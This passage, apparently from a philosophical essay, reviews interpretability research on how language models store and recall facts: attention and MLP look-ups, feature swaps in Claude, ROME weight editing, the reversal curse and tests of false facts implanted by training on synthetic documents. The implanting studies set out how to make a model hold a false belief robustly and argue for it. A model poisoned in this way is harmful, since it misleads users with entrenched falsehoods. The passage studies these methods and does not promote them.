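For the other two steps, the researchers stopped the final token from attending to chosen tokens over several consecutive layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, which suggests that the relation reaches the final token before the attribute does. These results support the claim that the model uses the information in the subject's vector, but they don't isolate one fact, because blocking "Australia" stops the final token from reading anything in that vector.

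In 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so the heads weren't just copying whatever was most prominent there. Later attention layers extracted the answer up to 50 percent less often when they received the subject's vector from an early layer, before the MLPs had enriched it, so the model was evidently using what the MLPs added.

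Attention heads also store facts in these models. In 30 percent of the successful extractions in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that factual recall in Qwen models depends more on attention.

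### Keys and values

An MLP can add "Canberra" to a vector because of the way it transforms its input. Leaving out some constant terms, the calculation is:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. Each key kᵢ is a list of weights, and the product x · kᵢ measures how well x matches it. The function f typically turns negative matches into zero. Each value vᵢ is another list of weights, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. The layer therefore works like a memory in which an input can match many entries at once, each to a different degree.

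Suppose each vector has only three numbers. In x, the first number is high for text about Australia, the second for text about capitals, and the third for text about France. In each value, the numbers are scores for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Paris". For "The capital of Australia is", let x be (2, 1, 0).

| Key | Match with x | Value | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
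| (1, −1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −1, which f turns into 0 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |

The output is (3, 2, 0), so "Canberra" scores higher than "Sydney". If the text mentions Australia but not capitals, x is (2, 0, 0). The first two matches are then both 2, and the same weights give the output (2, 4, 0), so "Sydney" scores higher.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined the keys of a model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 passages of training text that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned topics, such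 as television shows.

The values seemed to encode likely next words, at least in the upper layers. In those layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed the text that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. But a layer usually combined many values to make its prediction, rather than retrieving a separate entry for each answer. A typical input activated hundreds of key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value.

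A newer method, the sparse autoencoder, trains a second network to re-express a model's activations using only a few active units at a time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the model's own keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as those units. All this evidence supports only the information criterion, and the information that the keys carry is about the preceding text. If models stored only statistics about words, we would also expect to find pairs that respond to certain phrases and promote the usual next word.

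### An attempt to take the look-up apart

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain the look-up step in terms of individual neurons. The team studied a very simple kind of fact, which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes and Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

The team found that early attention layers combined the parts of a name at its last token, and that the next few MLPs looked up the person's sport. A linear function could then read the sport from the resulting vector. But the team could not break the look-up itself into meaningful steps. It was spread over many neurons in several MLPs, and these MLPs depended on one another, so they weren't simply repeating the same calculation. The team also trained a toy model to match pairs of integers with arbitrary labels, but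 it was no easier to interpret.

The team's best guess was that there isn't much more structure to find. This is plausible because nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball. In the worst case, a network that has to memorise arbitrary pairs could turn each name into a meaningless code and use that code to look up the answer, so its intermediate states would not represent anything.

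This failure doesn't help show that the model meets Yetman's conditions of information and use, but it isn't evidence against representation either. Those conditions concern what a state carries and does, so the vector the look-up produces can meet them even if nobody can explain how the model computed it. The result is more awkward for anyone who treats the weights as the vehicle of representation. If the team is right, one can say that a group of layers stores what sport Jordan plays, but not which weights in those layers stand for basketball. The team recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying their output.

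### Several contributions to one answer

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a messier process in the same Pythia model than the three-step account, which suggests that a model finds the one right attribute and passes it on. The vector at the final token is the sum of what all the heads and MLPs have added to it, and the score of each possible next word is roughly a linear function of that sum. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each part of the model had added to each word's score, and they found four kinds of contribution.

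- *Subject heads* attend to the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not they fit the question. In the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still promotes "basketball".
- *Relation heads* attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type. For capitals, they promote a range of cities, and the country in the prompt hardly affects which ones.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both and do some of each.
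- *MLPs* at the final token also promote many answers of the right type.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 points each to "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the relation heads add 2 points each to "Canberra" and "Paris". "Canberra" wins with 4 points, although neither group of heads alone puts it ahead. If the subject heads gave "Sydney" 5 points instead of 2, it would win even with no points from the relation heads. This may explain why GPT-2 ranks a country's biggest city above its capital.

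The calculation measures what each part adds to the output, so it is evidence about what the model uses, though weaker evidence than an intervention. It also shows that a state can help to produce "Canberra" without carrying any information about Australia. A relation head that promotes "Canberra" does so even when the question is about Germany. Only the sum of the parts depends on both the country and the relation, so if anything at the final token represents the whole fact, it is that sum rather than the output of any one head.

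Chughtai and colleagues think their findings partly explain why models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training the heads that attend to "Australia" and promote "Canberra" does not help the model retrieve "Australia" from "Canberra". The researchers call their evidence for this explanation indirect. They also have preliminary results suggesting that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

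### Reading an attribute with a linear map

If the vector at "Australia" contains the answer to many questions, the model needs some way of selecting one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map for each relation could do it. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token, partway through the model, and let F(s) be the final vector, from which the model predicts the next word. They proposed that:

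F(s) ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how the final vector changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is a constant for the relation, and β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the changes. The researchers computed such maps for 47 relations in GPT-J, including facts, common sense and grammar, and applied them to new subjects. For 48 percent of the relations, the map matched the full model's first token for most subjects. The maps did badly on other relations, such as a company's chief executive, even though the researchers had kept only examples that GPT-J got right. So the model must retrieve some facts in a more complicated way.

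Unlike some probes, the map can't have learned the answers from its own training, because eight examples don't contain the answer for a ninth subject and because W comes from the model's own calculations. The method worked much less well on the subject's initial vector, so enrichment mattered here too.

The map also offers a way to test use. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change this to "guitar", the researchers ran the map backwards and calculated what to add to the vector at "Davis":

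Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here o is the final vector for "trumpet" and o′ is the one for "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues report that such changes can control the model's answer. This is better evidence than blocking the whole subject provides, because the change targets one attribute.

Their title may slightly overstate their result. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that averaging slopes in this way requires only that F be smooth, a weaker condition than linearity. The evidence for linearity is therefore how well the map works on new subjects, and it works for only about half of the relations.

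*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tests for information more broadly, using a separate linear probe for each relation. The probes were tested on subjects absent from their training data and had to pick the answer from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Their score was the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so always ranking it first would score 1 and always ranking it second would score 0.5. At the best layer, the probes averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These scores are far above chance, but the probes still missed many facts, and the results don't show that the model reads the facts in the same way.

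### Replacing one state with another

The change to Miles Davis's vector is a special case of activation patching, in which researchers take an activation from one run of a model and insert it into another. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the vector at "France" in some layer.
2. Run it on "The capital of Australia is", but replace the vector at "Australia" in that layer with the saved one.
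3. See whether the answer changes from "Canberra" to "Paris".

If replacing a vector changes the country the model names, the later layers are getting the country from that vector. If the answer stays the same, the information has probably already moved to another token, or the model has a second copy of it. Repeating the test for every layer and token shows which of them the answer depends on. Another version starts with a damaged prompt and looks for activations that restore the right answer. Researchers have used it to decide where to edit facts.

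Patching directly tests whether the model uses the information in a vector, but the vector at "France" contains everything the model has gathered about France. A successful swap therefore doesn't show whether "Paris" was already in the vector or later layers retrieved it from "France". To tell which happened, researchers have to replace part of the vector rather than all of it.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

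Single neurons are smaller, but most respond to several unrelated things. To avoid this problem, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a substitute for the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The substitute has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable topic, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raised or lowered one another's activity. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

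One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas directly to "Austin", the kind of link Claude could have memorised.

The tests on Claude supported the longer route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals. Claude then answered with the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. They then turned down the Texas features and turned on features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

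This experiment is among the clearest evidence that a language model uses an internal state to recall a fact. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it meets Li and colleagues' condition that the internal state can't simply be read from the output. The swap also suggests that the model can reuse the step from a U.S. state to its capital, because that step worked on a "California" that hadn't come from any word in the prompt. But the Texas features represent at most a place. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas must be in whatever connects those features to "Austin", and the experiment doesn't show what form that connection takes.

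The examples are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic adds that, even for short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation. The original graphs did not explain why each head attended to particular tokens, although step three of factual recall depends on which tokens heads attend to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention.

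### Familiar names and invented answers

A model also needs some way to avoid answering when it has not stored the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name it had no information about. Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it wrote "Pickleball".

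The graphs suggested that Claude declines to answer by default. Some features promote the response that it can't answer in every conversation, and other features, which are active for familiar people and topics, suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates these known-entity features, so Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers turned them on for Michael Batkin, Claude named sports apparently at random, including chess. When they turned them down for Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find similar features for known and unknown entities.

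The mechanism can misfire. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline.

These experiments support the claim that the model uses information about whether a name is familiar, rather than information about any particular fact. The Karpathy case shows that Claude can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked about. The case may also be an example of misrepresentation on Harding's test, because weakening the state led to a better response. The state was wrong if it represents that Claude can answer, but accurate if it represents that the name is familiar, in which case the error lay in how the rest of the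 model used it. The intervention can't show which of these the state represents.

The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and turning on the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude decline to answer about Michael Jordan.

### One swap, several questions

Dallas is a single example, but a later paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), tested many in newer and more capable models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in activation space that, averaged over many contexts, made the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. They could then swap two words by exchanging an activation's strengths along the two directions and leaving the rest of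 the activation unchanged.

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When researchers swapped the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 prompts that each required one unstated intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54 percent of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had the number. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains some of "6".

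In another experiment, a model's answers depended mainly on a small part of the information that a probe could have used. The researchers averaged activations from many prompts to get a vector for each unspoken intermediate, then split the vector into a part made up of a few word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers stopped the word directions from changing as a result.

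In the experiment closest to the Canberra question, researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's middle layers while it processed prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers to those for China. This is the kind of common cause that Budding looks for. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for numbers.

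The success with countries also suggests revising the three-step account. If the early layers had already gathered every attribute of France, changing only the country in the middle layers should have left "Paris" in place. At least some of the look-up seems to happen later in these models, or they can repeat it when the country changes.

It is less clear that a model needs such a state to answer "The capital of Australia is". A successful swap shows that later layers can use the state, but they might have produced the usual answer without it. To test this, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, performance on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers much factual knowledge, barely changed. The paper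 therefore lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't depend on these directions. But performance on TriviaQA, which has no multiple-choice options, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Perhaps recognising the right answer in a list depends less on these directions than producing it does, or perhaps many trivia questions contain a hidden intermediate step. Removing the same directions from a large set of plain questions about capitals would help to distinguish these explanations.

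## Whether changing a stored fact changes what follows from it

Swapping "France" for "China" in a model's activations changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but the change lasted only while the model processed those prompts. To test a stored fact, researchers have to change the weights. If something in the weights represents the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, replacing Canberra with Melbourne should change every answer that depends on the fact and leave other answers alone. If the weights only associate a phrase with a word, the edit should change only how the model completes that phrase.

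| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is Australia's seat of government? | Canberra | Melbourne |
| What is the capital of the country that contains Uluru? | Canberra | Melbourne |
| Is Australia's capital on the coast? | No | Yes |
| Which country has Melbourne as its capital? | None | Australia |
| What is the biggest city in Australia? | Sydney | Sydney |
| What is the capital of New Zealand? | Wellington | Wellington |
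| In which year did Canberra get its name? | 1913 | 1913 |

Some questions have no clear right answer after the edit. Whether the embassies are in Melbourne depends on whether parliament left Canberra last week or never went there, and a one-sentence edit doesn't settle that.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, retrieves facts. They used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that starts with a damaged prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. They then restored single activations from a normal run to see how far the probability recovered.

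Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. The team therefore concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

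ROME then treats one of those MLPs as a memory with keys and values. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it takes a key k\* that the model computes at the end of "Eiffel Tower", and searches for a value v\* that makes the model say the tower is in Rome. It changes the layer's weight matrix W to:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The edit should therefore have little effect on most other subjects.

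Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false facts. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for nearly all edited prompts and 96.4 percent of rewordings. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer remained more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary further training of GPT-J succeeded on 96.6 percent of rewordings, but similar subjects kept their old answer only 10.3 percent of the time. The answers that should stay the same matter as much as those that should change, because a model that placed every landmark in Rome would still pass a test of rewordings.

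The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text that credited him with the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues regard this kind of generalisation as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post, reports further tests, mostly on GPT-2, that show the limits of this generalisation. The edited model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome only if the prompt named the tower. When asked about the sights of Rome, it wrote about the Colosseum, and when asked about Paris, it still mentioned the tower. An edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux had no effect when the prompt identified her by one of her films. The formula predicts these failures, because a prompt that doesn't name the subject produces a different key. Meng and colleagues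 acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

### Editing a fact where it doesn't seem to be

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that middle MLPs store facts. To check this, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. If an edit replaces the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. ROME worked well in almost every layer the team tried, including layers where tracing found little.

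A likely explanation is that the edit overrides the old fact without removing it. All the layers add to the same running sum, so a strong push towards "Rome" in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. This would also explain why the edited model still mentioned the tower when asked about Paris. A successful edit therefore shows that a model can use the kind of state the researchers inserted, but not that it originally stored the fact in that form or in that layer.

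### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test whether changing a stored fact also changes what follows from it. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, the benchmark makes six kinds of check on the edited model.

- *Logic:* Prince must become the brother's sibling.
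- *Steps beyond the new answer:* the professions of Prince's siblings must include the brother's.
- *Steps leading to the subject:* the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, must include the brother.
- *Other names:* "Prince Roger Nelson" must have the same new brother.
- *Preservation:* Prince's real sister must still be his sister.
- *Specificity:* Prince's mother must stay the same.

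The team tried three editing methods on five models. The edits usually changed the target fact, but the models did poorly on most of the checks. Larger models did better. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on two-step questions and that edits fail more often as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the logical checks the hardest.

The best method in the benchmark stated the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. The models could evidently draw more consequences from a sentence in the prompt than from an edit, so the editing methods are partly responsible for the poor scores. An unedited model may also have learned many consequences separately, for example from texts that mention embassies in Canberra, and an edit to the capital would leave those in place. Newer models can combine stored facts, as the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" showed.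 Poor ripple scores are therefore weak evidence that the facts a model learned in pretraining are isolated from one another.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also fail to infer what follows from a fact it learned in ordinary training, and that failure is harder to blame on a crude editing tool. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on statements about fictional people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, with each fact in 30 wordings. Given a description, the model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time if the description had come before the name in training, but never if the name had come first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. When the statement was in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly.

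The effect also appeared in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues write in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that training on more text doesn't remove the problem, because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. Adding reversed text to the training data does help. The fact about Canberra is a poor test case because people have often written it in both orders.

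The gap between direct and reversed questions is much smaller in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in its original context. GPT-5 encoded nearly all of them. Without extended reasoning, it could recall 82.9 percent of the encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

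Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't establish this. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and one option is Oasis. A model that has learned only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk. Reasoning could help such a model in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

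Some direct evidence suggests that models store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that fix the reversal problem by hiding parts of a sentence and having the model fill them in. These methods worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the name that the reversed question asks for; otherwise, accuracy fell to zero. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe often couldn't distinguish that pair from two unrelated facts. However, the models were small, and the researchers looked only for linear relations. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist even in models that can read a sentence in both directions.

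### One wording or many

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they controlled everything the models had read about each fact. They taught the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the rest. Models that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce the text but mostly couldn't answer questions about it, while models that had seen varied wordings and sentence orders could answer them. Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the models couldn't reverse facts at all, even when trained on varied text.

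The models trained on one wording learned something close to the isolated association that the editing test is meant to detect. They had stored the sentence but could do little with it except recite it. This no longer seems to be a problem for facts that appear on many web pages. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source's wording with natural rephrasings and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

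### How deeply an implanted fact goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of implanted facts. It compares three methods of implanting 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

- *Prompting:* they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- *Direct editing:* they used AlphaEdit, a more recent method of changing selected weights, to insert each part of the story as a separate claim.
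- *Synthetic documents:* they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted. They then trained Llama on these along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The documents described a whole situation in which the fact was true, including the kind of background and consequences that a one-sentence edit about Melbourne leaves out.

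To measure generality, the team gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The team asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false temperature in such tasks. AlphaEdit often inserted one consequence of a fact without the others.

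To test robustness, the team told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, but models trained on synthetic documents mostly held to it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. For example, a version of Qwen3-32B acknowledged that 350°F was the usual advice but still chose 450°F.

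The third measure was how similar implanted facts were to real knowledge inside the model. A standard truth probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, whether the falsehood was implanted through prompting or synthetic documents. The team then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 true and 20 false facts. They trained probes to pick out the implanted falsehoods and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training.

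| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good | Poor | Good on the standard probe, poor on the stricter one |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Good, except for some blatant falsehoods | Good, except for some blatant falsehoods | Good on the standard probe; only the most plausible facts passed the stricter one |

Plausibility made a large difference. The stricter probes could not detect false events dated after the model's training data ended, or three of the five false but believable events from before that date. They detected technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The facts that contradicted basic science were the most brittle. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false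 when asked to criticise a text containing it.

Detection by a probe doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference. Blatant falsehoods may be brittle for either of two reasons. The inverse cube law may clash with other facts that the model uses, which would mean that its facts are connected. Or it may just have to compete with far more sentences that state the correct law.

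Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents spread a fact much better than paraphrases of one description. This agrees with the biography results, although here the documents varied in kind as well as wording.

### Spread without storage

Two follow-ups from 2026 show that the three measures can give different results for the same model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any statement in a special part of the prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts and then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the original model relied on a new fact without mentioning the prompt 9 percent of the time. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When the new fact was false, words such as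 "false" and "wrong" hardly showed up in the trained model's internal states. But the model abandoned new facts under pressure more easily than models trained on each fact separately.

The weights of this model contained nothing about the new facts, yet the facts affected its answers to questions several steps removed. Such effects therefore show how a model uses a fact, but researchers need other evidence to show that the model has stored it. Sutradhar and Roger also found that the usual method, training on synthetic documents about one fact, made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. So even the most successful method partly fails the requirement to leave other answers unchanged.

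In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures who held outdated beliefs. After intensive character training, the model defended those beliefs 62 percent of the time when challenged and reasoned from them 70 percent of the time. But a truth probe's readings had moved only about an eighth of the way from "false" towards "true". A model can thus consistently act on a statement while its internal states still resemble those for falsehoods.

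### People have the same trouble

People fail some of these tests too. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which backward recall is harder. Calderon and colleagues compare a model's failures of recall to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, when a little effort may bring it back. People can also remember a fact and miss what follows from it. Someone may know that Canberra is Australia's capital and that embassies are usually in capitals, and still look for an embassy in Sydney.

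A model's recall of facts from training should be compared with a person's recall of something learned months ago. A person who read a sentence a minute ago still has it in mind, which is more like a model with the sentence in its prompt, and models reverse such sentences easily. Even for facts learned months ago, Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as GPT-3's complete failure. The reply is therefore strong for GPT-5, which has a gap of 9 points, but weak for a model that learned a fact in one order and, when asked in the other, gives the right name no higher probability than a random one.

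### How much spread is enough

A fact has endlessly many consequences and no person draws them all, so no criterion can require a system to draw every one. A criterion can reasonably require three things: that the fact survive rewording, that it affect several different kinds of answer when the system has the other facts it needs and time to reason, and that changing it leave most unrelated answers alone. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a similar standard in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They hold that a model grasps that Michael Jordan is a basketball player if it links its concept of Jordan to its concept of a basketball player, rather than merely assigning the sentence a high probability.

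Reverse recall should not be required for a model to count as representing a fact. A printed telephone directory is easy to search by name and nearly useless for finding out whose number you have, but each entry still gives a person's number and can be wrong. The order of the entries limits how you can look up the information but doesn't change the information itself. Failure at reverse recall does count against the idea that a model uses a single entry to answer every question about a fact.

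Biographies that a model learned in one wording fail this standard. A ROME edit does better but is still limited, since it works only when the prompt names the subject. A model can use a plausible fact learned from synthetic documents in varied ways about as well as a pupil can use a remembered fact, though learning it does more damage elsewhere.

### Documents without a fact

An implanted falsehood can meet the functional criterion without meeting the causal one. The model's state about baking cakes at 450°F can be traced through 40,000 documents to a few researchers, but not to a fact about bakers, because bakers don't use that temperature. On Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which means this state cannot carry the information that bakers use 450°F. Yet it guides code, safety advice and budgets as a true one would. A true biography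 that the model saw in only one wording meets the causal criterion, since the stored state traces back to the person's life, but it plays almost no role in the model's answers.

The implanted state could represent something even though no corresponding fact caused it. A pupil who reads a misprint in a textbook may remember for years that Sydney is the capital of Australia. No such fact caused this memory, but the memory must have content, because the pupil is plainly wrong about something.

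A causal theorist can instead build the content from parts, as with the thought of a unicorn. The state's role in the model would then combine "cake" and "450°F" into a false claim. Alternatively, the theorist can apply the information test to a whole class of states. If most of a model's states about capitals would have been different had the capitals been different, one implanted falsehood is an isolated error in a reliable class, like a misprint in a good atlas. This second answer requires most states in the class to be reliable. If a model had learned every capital from invented documents, its states would have the same uses but no connection to the real capitals, and the theorist would have to say that none of them represents which city is the capital.

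## Whether the content is text, opinion or the world

The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, though many people believe it is. The wall is only a few metres wide, and the smallest detail a human eye can pick out at that distance is about 110 kilometres across. Suppose writers in a model's training text repeated the mistake far more often than they corrected it, and the model completes "The only human structure visible from the Moon is" with "the Great Wall of China". The completion is false, but it is a good prediction of how the text would continue.

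Suppose also that the state behind this answer passes the causal test, because it traces back to documents, and the functional test, because the model uses it to answer many different questions. Whether the state is mistaken still depends on what it represents.

| If the state stands for | It is accurate if | So the state is |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in text | Such sentences usually continue with "the Great Wall of China" | Accurate |
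| What people believe | People think the wall is visible from the Moon | Accurate |
| The world | The wall is visible from the Moon | Inaccurate |

A state misrepresents only if it fails by its own standard, not by one that an observer applies when comparing the answer with the world. Something about the model or its history must therefore determine which row of the table applies. The Canberra example can't show which row that is, because "Canberra" is the right answer by all three standards.

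### An error or a second meaning

Most interpretability methods look for correlations, but correlations can't provide a standard for when a representation is wrong. The alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen point out in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that this is the disjunction problem again, since any apparent error could instead be a second meaning of the representation.

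Petersen also argues that if a language model writes that the earth is flat, we can call this a mistake only by relying on our own understanding, as we do with an error in Wikipedia. By the model's own standard, which is predicting tokens, it seems to be doing a good job.

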